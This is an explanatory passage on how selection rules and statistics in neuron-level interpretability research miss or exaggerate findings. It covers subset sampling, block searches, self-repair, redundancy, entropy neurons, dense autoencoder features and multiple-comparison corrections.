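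Additivity is therefore a useful but rough approximation, since a correlation of 0.65 accounts for about 42% of the variance. The gap between the two figures also suggests that a score from random sets measures a component's contribution when many others are missing, which can differ from its effect when everything else is intact. The method also saved no computation here, because Shah and colleagues used 100,000 random sets, more than four times the number of filters. They used that many because they wanted to predict the effects of whole sets accurately. Finding only a few large effects takes far fewer sets.

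Additivity may also hold better in some parts of a model than in others. *ProxySPEX* (2025) fitted interactions between attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B on history questions and found that these interactions mattered much more in the deeper layers, especially between heads in the same layer. Neurons could behave differently, but this finding is a reason to be more careful with estimates for late layers.

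Attribution patching ranks neurons in fewer passes than subset sampling, so Kramár and colleagues suggest keeping subset sampling for studies that patch whole layers at many token positions over many prompts, where a gradient may be a poor guide.

### Searching the strongest blocks

Another way to patch many nodes at once is to divide them into fixed blocks. Kramár and colleagues assign nodes to blocks at random, patch each block, and then patch individual nodes, starting with those in the block with the largest effect.

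The best block size balances the number of blocks to test against the number of nodes to test inside each. If only one of 9.2 million nodes matters, blocks of about 3,000 nodes are ideal, because testing the blocks takes about 3,000 passes and testing the nodes in the strongest block takes about 3,000 more.

A hierarchical search avoids the compromise by nesting blocks inside larger blocks. At each level, it tests the parts of the strongest block, then continues the search within the strongest part. With three parts per block, finding the one important node takes about 15 levels of three passes each, or 45 passes. Kramár and colleagues chose three because the number of passes is proportional to *B* ÷ ln *B*, where *B* is the number of parts per block, and three is the whole number that minimises this ratio.

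In real models, a block's total effect can be a poor guide to the effects of its individual nodes. Two nodes with effects of +1 and −1 in the same block cancel, so the search may never examine them individually. A block of 250 nodes that each contribute 0.01 has a total effect of 2.5, so the search examines it before a block with one node of effect 1. Subset sampling is less prone to these errors because it draws new sets each time.

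In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) met similar problems in simulations of a fly's nervous system. Their search tries removing a large group of neurons and, if the behaviour fails, splits the group and tests the parts. Finding *k* necessary neurons among *n* would take a number of tests proportional to *k* log *n*, but only if keeping more neurons never makes the behaviour worse and every group that fails the test contains a necessary neuron. Mahdavi and colleagues state that their simulations do not meet these conditions.

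The search still worked fairly well on a published 148-neuron circuit for walking. It recovered the circuit exactly in three of seven runs and found a different circuit of the same size in two more, using 66 to 97 tests per run. In a simulation of the whole central nervous system, a batched version of the search did worse than a method that also removes small random bundles and swaps groups in and out. Mahdavi and colleagues warn that testing coarse groups first can permanently exclude a circuit whose neurons are spread over many groups.

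Blocks can also be chosen by correlation instead of at random. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) builds a tree in which units with strongly correlated activations share a branch. The method starts with a whole layer and tests whether each cluster carries information about the target that the rest of the layer lacks. It moves down a branch only after a positive result. Two near-duplicate units may each fail this test, since each makes the other redundant, but the cluster that contains both can pass.

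The procedure also limits the chance of making any false discovery in a layer to a level such as 5% by requiring stronger evidence for smaller clusters. In a layer of 1,000 units, the *p*-value must be below 5% for the whole layer, 0.5% for a cluster of 100, and 0.005% for a single unit. The researchers applied the procedure to a model that predicts the activity of DNA sequences. They tested both the units' activations and scores for each unit's relevance to the prediction, without patching any units.

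### An upper bound on what the ranking missed

Kramár and colleagues also use subset sampling to check the nodes that AtP\* ranked too low for verification:

1. Set aside the top *K* nodes in the ranking (1,024 in their experiments).
2. Patch random sets of the remaining nodes. For each node, compute *d*, the difference between sets with and without it, and the standard error *s* of that difference.
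3. Choose a threshold θ and test, for each node, the hypothesis that its true effect is at least θ. The test statistic is

*t* = (θ − |*d*|) ÷ *s*

4. Take the largest *p*-value among all the nodes.
5. Find the lowest θ for which this *p*-value is still below 5%. With 95% confidence, no remaining node has an effect larger than that.

The test is a standard Welch's *t*-test, but its null hypothesis is that a large effect exists, and the researcher needs enough data to rule that out. The usual null hypothesis is that a node has no effect. In that case, a node can fail to reach significance simply because there were too few passes, so a negative result is weak evidence that the node is unimportant. With the reversed hypothesis, too few passes produce a high bound, so the researcher can see that the check is inconclusive.

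For example, if a node has a *d* of 0.03 and an *s* of 0.01, the lowest θ that the test can rule out at 95% confidence is about 0.046. The bound for all the nodes is the highest of these values. It needs no correction for the number of nodes, because the conclusion requires rejecting the hypothesis for every node, including the one with the largest *p*-value.

The number of nodes still matters because, with millions of them, noise alone will put some *d* more than five standard errors from zero. The bound would then be about seven standard errors even if none of the remaining nodes had any effect. It therefore helps to rank the nodes first and set aside the strongest. The noise in subset sampling comes from the effects of the other nodes in the sets, so this removes much of it.

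Fairly early in one of Kramár and colleagues' tests, on a single prompt pair, the bound picked up the largest effect that the ranking had missed. In another test, over a distribution of prompts with no large effect left to find, the bound kept falling as they added passes.

The subset-sampling check adds much less compute, relative to verification, when a study uses many prompt pairs. Verifying 1,024 nodes on one pair takes 1,024 passes, and 10,000 passes of subset sampling adds about ten times that. On 100 pairs, verification takes 102,400 passes because each node needs a pass on every pair. Subset sampling draws a new pair for each pass and averages over pairs, so the same 10,000 passes would add only about 10%. Differences between prompts add some noise, so subset sampling may need more passes, but not in proportion to the number of pairs.

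The bound depends on the same assumptions as subset sampling. If interactions shrink a node's estimated effect, as when another unit compensates for its loss, the true effect may exceed the bound. The test also assumes that the measured effects are roughly normally distributed. Kramár and colleagues found that they tended to be, but note that a bootstrap, which resamples the measurements instead of assuming a distribution, may be more reliable.

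Over many prompts, the bound applies to a node's signed average effect, so a node can fall below it if its effect changes sign between prompts or appears on only a few of them. Finding such nodes requires running the check separately on smaller groups of prompts.

### Inputs are a sample too

Researchers also choose the inputs on which they examine neurons. Most automated descriptions come from the passages or images that activate a neuron most strongly, and researchers often judge a description by how well it fits those same inputs. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that this ignores both weaker activations and inputs that fit the description but leave the neuron inactive. For example, if a neuron responds only to golden retrievers, the description "animal" fits all of its top images, even though other animals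 leave the neuron inactive.

They instead measure the correlation, over all inputs, between a neuron's activation and the presence of the concept in its description. The activations are easy to record, but people have to label whether each image contains the concept. Labelling the whole test set for one description would cost about $600.

Uniform sampling reduces the cost but works badly for rare concepts. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, a random sample of 90 images has a 91% chance of containing none, which leaves nothing to correlate. Oikarinen and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws the most informative inputs more often and then corrects for having done so:

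estimated correlation = average over the sample of (*p*ᵢ ÷ *q*ᵢ) × *a*ᵢ × *c*ᵢ

Here *a*ᵢ is the neuron's activation on input *i* and *c*ᵢ is the label, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability of drawing the input is *p*ᵢ under uniform sampling and *q*ᵢ under the new scheme. An input that is 50 times as likely to be drawn under the new scheme counts one fiftieth as much.

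The ideal *q*ᵢ is proportional to the size of *a*ᵢ × *c*ᵢ, but *c*ᵢ is unknown until someone labels the image. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore estimate it with SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. They add a small constant so that every image can be selected, even when SigLIP is wrong about it. The method needed about a thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling for the same accuracy.

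They used it to compare five ways of describing neurons, on 100 random neurons from each of two image classifiers. The average correlations were low, at most 0.24. The best method, which two of the researchers had developed earlier, was the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations. The researchers suggest that methods based on language models did worse partly because these methods use only the strongest activations and produce descriptions that are too specific. The ranking is less certain than that explanation implies, because SigLIP also helped to write the best method's descriptions and to interpret the human labels. When the researchers left SigLIP out of the interpretation, the best method's lead was not much larger than the sampling error.

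The choice of inputs matters just as much for language models. In *Sparse Transformer*, half the test inputs activated the neuron, and the researchers favoured strong activations when choosing those inputs. The 87% accuracy is fair for comparing two models, but it does not apply to ordinary text, where most neurons of a sparse model are usually inactive. Suppose a neuron activates on 1% of passages, and its description correctly classifies 87% of the passages that activate it and 87% of those that don't. Only about 6% of the passages that the description picks out would activate the neuron.

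Importance sampling could give the missing figure for ordinary text at a reasonable cost, and it does not require a model like SigLIP. Oikarinen and colleagues found that drawing inputs in proportion to the square of the neuron's activation, plus a small constant, also worked much better than uniform sampling. Researchers who have recorded a neuron's activations need nothing else to do this.

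## Mechanisms that a selection can hide

Some false negatives happen by chance, such as when a noisy estimate puts an important neuron just below the cut-off. Others are systematic, because a selection rule can rank a whole kind of mechanism too low. Adding prompts or forward passes doesn't correct this, but a different rule would often have found the mechanism.

### Selective neurons and important neurons

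Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, write that neuroscientists long concentrated on cells with clear tuning, meaning a preference for a particular stimulus, partly because their recording techniques limited what they could measure. Later work found that such cells are relatively uncommon, and that cells with ambiguous tuning often carry a lot of information about the task, especially as a group. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), deep learning researchers adopted the focus on clearly tuned cells from neuroscience, often without checking that a unit's preferences had anything to do with its importance.

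Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, did check, using image classifiers. If *m* is a unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and *r* is its mean activation on all the other classes, then

selectivity = (*m* − *r*) ÷ (*m* + *r*)

A unit's selectivity is 0 if it responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. Ablating a single highly selective unit did no more damage than ablating a single unselective one. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network that classifies small photographs it was −0.43, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mainly from the early layers.

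Overall accuracy is a poor measure of damage if a unit matters for only a few classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) ablated a unit that responds to beds in a network that recognises 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the overall figure by only 0.06 points. Ablating the ten most important units for a class, chosen one after another, lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40 points on average, while ablating random units barely lowered it. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise found some units that matter for most classes and others that matter for only a few.

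Zhou and colleagues also found that selective units tended to have a larger maximum effect on any one class. Barrett and colleagues put that correlation at about 0.22 and note that many highly selective units were still unimportant.

Comparing neurons across layers can also distort the result. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, ranked the neurons of small classifiers by their mutual information with the class, then zeroed more and more of them. Within a single layer, zeroing the most informative neurons generally did the most damage. But when they ranked the whole network together, zeroing the least informative neurons first lowered accuracy faster than zeroing neurons at random. The bottom of that ranking consisted mostly of first-layer neurons, which individually carry little information about the class but which all later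 layers depend on. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, where a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. The pattern was clear in networks that used ReLU, a common nonlinearity, and less clear in others.

Ablation can't show whether a network needs to develop selective units, because it removes a unit from a network that has already developed around it. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) therefore added a penalty on class selectivity to the training objective. In one image classifier, they reduced average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%. In another, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Rewarding selectivity made every network perform worse. So a network can do these tasks with very little class selectivity, though an ordinary network may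 still rely on the selective units it has.

All this work concerns image classes, and the numbers may not carry over to language models. It is still a good reason not to shortlist neurons by how clear their meaning is. Ranking neurons by their effect on each behaviour separately, and comparing them within layers, would identify both the bed unit and an important unit with no obvious meaning.

### A neuron that carries only noise

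Some neurons are useful only in combination with others. One example is neuron B, which carries only the noise in another neuron, A, and which the mean-difference pre-filter discards. To see how much discarding B can matter, suppose A's activation is 1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular nouns, plus noise with a standard deviation of 2.

A probe that reads only A does best by predicting "plural" whenever the activation is above zero. It is right 69% of the time, because the noise only has to shift the activation by half a standard deviation in the wrong direction to push it across zero. With both neurons, the probe can subtract B from A and predict number with 100% accuracy. A researcher who leaves out B therefore concludes that these neurons encode number only weakly.

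A more refined single-neuron score would not help, because B's activation is independent of the label. Their mutual information is therefore zero, and a probe on B alone does no better than chance. A greedy search would find B, because once a probe has A, adding B improves it more than adding any other neuron could. A linear probe on all the neurons would also find B, by giving A a positive weight and B a negative one. Both methods fail if the filter has already removed B.

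Amjad and colleagues describe a harder case. Two neurons are each either on or off, and the class depends on whether exactly one of them is on. Neither neuron predicts the class by itself, so nothing leads a greedy search to start with either. No weighted sum of the two separates the classes either. Amjad and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in the first layer of one of their networks. The neurons in that layer varied a lot but were individually uninformative, and zeroing them in order of rank did much the same damage as zeroing them at random.

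Interventions can find such neurons if the model uses them. When the output depends on whether exactly one of two neurons is on, zeroing one makes the output depend only on the other, and accuracy falls to 50%. If the model computes A minus B, mean-ablating B lowers accuracy from 100% to 69%.

Activation patching can still miss B. If the noise reflects something that both prompts share, such as the topic of the sentence, B has the same activation on both, so patching it changes nothing. Closely matched prompts isolate one difference, but they hide every unit that responds only to what the prompts have in common.

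### Two neurons that can do the same job

Redundancy causes false negatives in methods that otherwise give strong evidence. Suppose either of two neurons, C and D, is enough to raise the logit difference between "are" and "is" by 3. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, but ablating both lowers the difference by 3.

Subset sampling, which patches random sets of nodes, hardly does better. A set that contains C has an effect only if it also contains D, which happens with probability *p*, the inclusion probability. If C and D are the only nodes that matter, sets without C have no effect at all, so

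estimated effect of C = *p* × 3

With *p* at 1%, the estimate is 0.03. Detecting an estimate 100 times smaller takes 10,000 times as many passes, and raising *p* would add error from the other nodes' interactions. The upper bound on missed nodes does not solve the problem either, because it limits each node's own effect, and C's own effect is zero.

Patching in the opposite direction finds both neurons. Neither C nor D is active on "The key to the cabinet", and inserting either neuron's activation from "The keys to the cabinet" alone raises the logit difference by 3. However, this direction misses neurons when a behaviour needs two of them at once, because inserting only one does nothing. Ablation finds these neurons, since removing either one destroys the behaviour. Patching in both directions therefore finds the neurons in both cases, but takes twice as much compute. Once a researcher has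 found C, they can also ablate it permanently and rank the remaining neurons again, since D will then show its full effect.

The redundancy can be large. In one layer of 500 neurons, Amjad and colleagues found that 100 of the most informative neurons were enough for full accuracy, but they had to zero about 250 to destroy the network's ability to classify. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls such cases overdetermination, meaning that several causes are each sufficient for the same outcome. As a result, researchers can find several incompatible explanations of a behaviour, each of which passes a causal test.

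### Self-repair

In the example of C and D, both neurons are active from the start, but sometimes the backup appears only after the ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model in *The Hydra Effect*. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as the sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts. Before and after each replacement, they measured every layer's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token without passing through other layers.

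Ablating the attention heads of layer 18, for example, increased the direct effect of a later attention layer. Late MLP layers that normally lower the preferred token's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and could otherwise have explained this robustness.

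A ranking by ablation would count only about 30% of what such a layer contributes directly in the intact model. McGrath and colleagues warn that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation, which would make the ranking least accurate for the most important components.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads on ordinary text. They define

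self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In several model families, many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on average. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the ablation improved the prediction.

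Part of this self-repair is a side effect of the ablation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output tends to reduce that length, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining components become larger. Rushing and Nanda attribute up to about 30% of self-repair to this effect, on average. Zero ablation changes the length most, so they suggest avoiding it or holding the divisor fixed.

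They also think self-repair does limited harm to the search for circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest and will usually stay at the top of the ranking even if their measured effects are greatly reduced. This seems right for the strongest units, but not for borderline ones or where the repair is nearly complete. Neither study ablated single neurons, so their figures may not apply to neurons. A simple precaution is to compute direct effects as well, which takes little computation, and to re-examine any unit with a large direct effect but a small ablation effect.

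### Neurons that several languages share

A selection rule can also miss neurons because it assumes the wrong categories. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* introduces a rule that does not assume that a language neuron belongs to one language. For each neuron, it estimates the distribution of activations in each of seven languages. It then measures how much each pair of distributions overlaps:

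overlap = ∫ min(*p*₁(*v*), *p*₂(*v*)) d*v*

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probability densities of the activation *v* in the two languages. The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. For each neuron, the rule divides the languages into two groups whose activation distributions overlap as little as possible, and associates the neuron with the smaller group. It keeps the neurons with the least overlap between groups.

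In Llama 3.1 8B, 93.3% of the neurons that this rule associated with Chinese were shared with other languages, and 57.6% were shared only with Japanese. Rules designed to find single-language neurons had missed most of this sharing. The researchers set the neurons chosen for Chinese alone to their average activation in the other languages and measured the loss on Chinese Wikipedia text. The loss rose by 0.33 with the neurons chosen by Tang and colleagues' entropy rule, by 0.10 with those from a later variant of that rule, and by 0.01 with the new rule's own single-language neurons. Doing the same to the 232 neurons shared only by Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. The researchers suggest that the two languages share neurons because they share characters.

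Someone who looked only for single-language neurons could have concluded that Llama has almost no neurons for Chinese. Including neurons that several languages share is not quite enough to fix this. The later variant of the entropy rule includes them and assigned 407 to Chinese and Japanese, but over the four most common groups, the neurons it chose did about a seventh as much damage per neuron as those chosen by comparing whole distributions.

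The entropy rule may also find few English neurons because it counts only activations above zero, so it misses neurons whose English activations are distinctive but negative. In Llama 3.1 8B, intervening on the English neurons selected by the new rule raised the loss on English by 1.47, while intervening on those selected by either version of the entropy rule had no measurable effect. Tang and colleagues counted neurons in a different model, so this result does not establish why they found so few.

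### Neurons that act through normalisation

Saturated attention and cancelling paths can hide a neuron's indirect effect from a gradient. The final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its length, can hide an indirect effect from several other methods. Suppose the stream has three coordinates, and the logits depend only on the first two after normalisation. If the stream is (3, 4, 0), its length is 5, so the first two coordinates become 0.6 and 0.8. If a neuron adds 12 to the third coordinate before normalisation, the length rises to 13, and the first two become 0.23 and 0.31. The neuron has added nothing to the first two coordinates, but normalisation has shrunk the gap between them from 0.2 to 0.08. The same token is still the most likely, but its probability is lower.

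*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed that entropy neurons work in this way and found them in the last layer of models from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B. In the smallest GPT-2, about 12 of the residual stream's 768 directions barely affect the logits, and entropy neurons write almost only to those directions.

Direct logit attribution, a common way to interpret a neuron in the last layer, multiplies the neuron's output weights by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. Entropy neurons look unimportant by this measure. RelP would also miss them, because it treats the normalisation divisor as a constant. A test of accuracy would not detect them either, since these neurons rarely change which token is most likely.

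Stolfo and colleagues, following earlier work, looked for them by their weights. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that has kept large output weights without affecting the logits directly probably does something useful by another route. To confirm the route, they replaced each neuron's activation with its mean twice, once as usual and once with the normalisation's divisor held at its original value, and computed

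share of the effect through normalisation = 1 − (effect with the divisor fixed ÷ total effect)

For 100 random neurons, the two effects did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases the effect with the divisor fixed was a small fraction of the total. A simpler way to start a search is to compute how much of each neuron's output vector lies in the directions that barely influence the logits, which requires no forward passes.

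The same work describes token frequency neurons, which raise or lower every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. If the output measure compares two similarly common words, most of these neurons' effect cancels. Also measuring the entropy of the model's predictions would help reveal both kinds of neuron.

### Neurons that suppress an output

Some neurons lower the probability of a token that earlier components have promoted. RACE and rankings that start from the highest positive effect both miss these neurons.

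Suppressive neurons are also one cause of self-repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's logit, and a later neuron reacts to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also stops this subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found small sets of neurons in the last MLP layer that behave like this. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, they ablated a late attention head on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect. In more than 40% of cases, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of that effect.

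Which neurons react depends on the prompt. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M and examined the tokens with the most self-repair. No neuron ranked among the top ten contributors on more than 16% of those tokens. Averaging over many prompts would therefore give each neuron a low score even if suppression as a whole were strong. Ranking neurons separately for each prompt, by the absolute size of their effects, makes the ones that react easier to find.

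Later layers also counteract earlier ones when nothing is ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, adjacent layers tended to add partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two vectors are equally long, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. GPT-2 and Phi models did not show the pattern, and it was absent early in the training of OLMo 7B.

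This matters for scores that measure only a neuron's effect on its own block's output. A neuron may contribute a lot to that output even though the next layer removes part of the contribution, so estimating the effect on the final output is safer. The size of this correction also depends on how much the earlier layer added, so ablating a neuron may reduce the correction too. Patrawala and colleagues measured attention and MLP outputs, not single neurons, so we don't yet know how many neurons make the correction.

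### Units that are rarely active

A ranking cannot measure the importance of a unit that is inactive on all of a study's prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) scored 425,984 learned features from Gemma 2 2B. On each pair of prompts, only about 10,700 to 31,100 features (2.5% to 7.3%) received a nonzero score, because the others had the same activation on both prompts. A score of zero therefore does not distinguish a feature that never matters from one that the prompts did not activate.

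Adding prompts is a slow way to detect rarely active units. A unit that activates on one prompt in 10,000 has a 3% chance of activating at least once in a set of 300. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 prompts. Even then, the unit will be active on only about three of them, so its average effect over the whole set will be about 10,000 times smaller than its effect when active.

Starting from the neuron is more efficient. If a program has already saved the 20 passages on which each neuron was most active, a researcher can ablate the neuron on those passages and see what changes. For all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, this takes about 9.2 million passes with a neuron ablated, plus up to 9.2 million ordinary passes for comparison. At 100 passes a second, that is about one to two days. The results show what a neuron does when it is strongly active, but not how much it contributes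 to a particular task.

### Units that are nearly always active

Researchers often discard units at the other extreme, those active on a large share of tokens, as noise. A sparse autoencoder should produce features that are active only occasionally, so these dense features look like training failures. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes several that recurred in GPT-2. The two densest, active on about 40% and 35% of tokens, became stronger towards the end or the beginning of the text. Others came in pairs that pointed in nearly opposite directions, which the researchers conjectured were symptoms of failed optimisation.

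Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense features, those active on more than 10% of tokens, are an artifact of autoencoder training. They identified the dense features in an autoencoder for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of these features from the model's activations, and trained a new autoencoder on the rest. This new autoencoder learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of sparser features, the new autoencoder still learned many dense ones. The dense features therefore seem to reflect something in the model's activations.

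The opposite pairs arise because a feature's activation in these autoencoders cannot be negative, so representing a quantity that can be positive or negative takes two features. Ablating only one of the pair removes only half of that quantity's range.

Sun and colleagues identified several roles for dense features. Some track the distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. Others promote words that start with a particular letter, and for one such feature, 98 of the 100 most affected tokens begin with R. A few lie in directions that barely influence the logits. Some of these changed the model's confidence when ablated, much as entropy neurons do. Ablating others in this group had a negligible effect, so density alone does not show that a feature is useful.

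Some dense features in the middle layers appear to stand for different ideas in different texts. Sun and colleagues amplified such features and used a language model to judge which idea the resulting text matched. For the pairs of features where this steering worked best, the model's judgment was uncertain in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. A description of such a feature based on its strongest activations across many texts would probably be vague or wrong.

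Activation patching with matched prompts can hide dense units even if nobody discards them. "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" are equally long, so a unit that tracks only position has the same activation on both and scores zero, whether or not the model needs it. Task-specific filters, such as those in RACE and in some of Arora and colleagues' circuits, exclude dense units more directly. This makes sense when the aim is to find what distinguishes one task from others. To support a claim about everything a task requires, the researcher should restore the discarded units and measure the effect of ablating them, replacing their activations with their means or with values from unrelated text instead of a matched prompt.

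## Findings that selection creates or exaggerates

A search through hundreds of thousands of neurons will turn up strong matches for a property by chance, even if no neuron has anything to do with that property.

### A search with nothing to find

Suppose a researcher records all 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B on 500 answers, half correct and half incorrect, and looks for neurons whose activations predict whether an answer is correct. Suppose also that every activation is random noise, unrelated to whether the answer is correct and to the other neurons.

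When there is nothing to find, a test with a threshold of *p* < 0.05 still gives a positive result 5% of the time. Over 348,160 tests, that comes to about 17,400 "significant" neurons. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem.

The top-ranked neuron looks even more convincing. With 500 examples, the estimate of a correlation that is really zero has a standard error of 1/√500, or about 0.045. The largest of 348,160 such estimates will typically be about 4.7 standard errors from zero, a correlation of about 0.21. If the researcher had picked that neuron in advance and tested no others, that correlation would have a *p*-value of about two in a million.

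The researcher might then add up the ten best neurons, flipping the sign of any that are more active on incorrect answers. Each has a correlation of about 0.2 with the label, so the share of answers that the sum classifies correctly is

accuracy = Φ(√10 × 0.2 ÷ √(1 − 0.2²)) = Φ(0.65) = 74%

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations. On 500 new answers, the same ten neurons would be right 50% of the time.

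Neurons in a real model are correlated with one another, so there are fewer independent chances for a coincidence. This lowers the strongest chance correlation only a little. With a tenth as many independent neurons, it would still be about 0.19. Using more examples lowers it much more, to about 0.02 with 50,000 answers.

Now suppose that one neuron has a true correlation of 0.15 and the rest are still noise. With 500 answers, its measured correlation has only about an 8% chance of exceeding 0.21, the typical highest value among the noise neurons. If it does, the measurement is at least 40% too high. Ranking therefore tends to exaggerate the effect of the top neuron, even when that effect is real.

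### Using the same data twice

The 74% arises because the researcher used the same 500 answers to choose the neurons and to measure how well they predict. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) call this double dipping in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. They demonstrated it with brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the scans to select the voxels (the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain) whose activity differed between any two conditions. They split the scans into one half for training a classifier and another for testing it only after this selection.

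The classifier appeared to identify both the kind of object and the kind of judgement with more than 90% accuracy, but it did equally well when the researchers replaced the scans with random numbers. When they selected voxels without using the test half of the data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the kind of judgement also fell to chance, so selection had created that finding. Accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75%, so selection had exaggerated that finding.

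This mistake is easy to miss because the classifier had a separate test set. In the neuron example, a researcher could choose the ten neurons using all 500 answers, then train a probe on 400 of those answers and test it on the other 100. The probe would still seem to be right more than 70% of the time, because the neurons were chosen partly for happening to match those 100 labels. In cross-validation, where each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, the researcher has to select the neurons again for each turn, using only the remaining data.

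Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked all 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found double dipping in 57, and another 20 gave too little information to tell. They did not conclude that all these papers were wrong, since the distortion may be small or the main claim may rest on other evidence.

Sorting neurons into groups can have the same effect as ranking them. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of researchers who find no overall change in the firing of biological neurons after a treatment, then split the neurons by how active they were beforehand. The quiet neurons appear to have sped up and the active ones to have slowed down. This can happen without any treatment, because some neurons were quiet only by chance at the first measurement. Someone who grouped a language model's neurons by their activations on a few prompts,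 fine-tuned the model and measured the neurons again on different prompts could find the same pattern.

Choosing and testing neurons on the same data is safe if, when there is no effect, the criterion for choosing is independent of the test result. A filter that keeps the neurons with the highest average activation over all 500 answers, ignoring the labels, is usually safe. But suppose 450 answers are correct and 50 are incorrect, and the filter ranks neurons by the sum of their average activations on each group. The average over 50 answers is noisier, so the filter tends to keep neurons that happened to be more active on the incorrect answers, which biases a later comparison of the two groups.

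### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 348,160 neurons, it requires a *p*-value below 0.05 ÷ 348,160, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. This keeps the chance of even one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, at or below 5%. With 500 answers, a neuron needs a correlation of about 0.23 to pass, so the best noise neuron, at 0.21, usually fails.

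With 500 answers, most neurons with modest real effects fail too. One with a true correlation of 0.15 would pass only about 3% of the time, compared with about 93% with 2,000 answers. Bennett, Baird and colleagues point out in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* that the correction is also stricter than necessary when units are correlated. They put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. A standard analysis with an uncorrected threshold of *p* < 0.001 found activity in the salmon's brain cavity and spinal column. After correction there was none, even with the permitted error rate raised to 25%.

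A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the units selected. The usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, works as follows:

1. Sort the *N* *p*-values from smallest to largest.
2. Choose the acceptable rate *q*, such as 10%.
3. Find the largest rank *k* at which the *p*-value is no more than *q* × *k* ÷ *N*.
4. Select the first *k* units.

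Suppose that 1,000 of the 348,160 neurons really encode the label, strongly enough to pass any of these thresholds. Without a correction, the test would also select about 17,400 false positives. With *q* at 10%, the procedure would select about 1,110 neurons, of which about 110 would be false positives. Its threshold would be about 0.0003, more than 2,000 times as high as Bonferroni's.

The 10% is an average over many repetitions of the study, so a particular list can be worse. It also applies to the list as a whole, so if a researcher picks out the 20 neurons with the most interesting descriptions, more than 10% of those may be false.

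Neither correction removes the exaggeration of effects. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in D. They located the region by comparing A with D, with a proper correction for multiple tests, and then compared A with B on the same data. The second comparison was significant in 20 of 100 simulations, when there should have been about five. A stricter threshold can make the exaggeration worse. If the neuron with a true correlation of 0.15 passes the Bonferroni threshold, its measured correlation must be at least 0.23, which is more than 50% too high.

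A correction also covers only the tests that the researcher counts. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) lists eight choices in a search for circuits, including the kind of ablation, the output measure, the size of the circuit and the wording of the prompts. Two options for each would give 256 ways to run the analysis. The paper found that circuits varied widely with such choices, even though every option came from a published implementation. The circuits were still more stable than random ones of the same size, with an instability of 0.27 compared with 0.42, so the search did find something. The study covers one model and one task.

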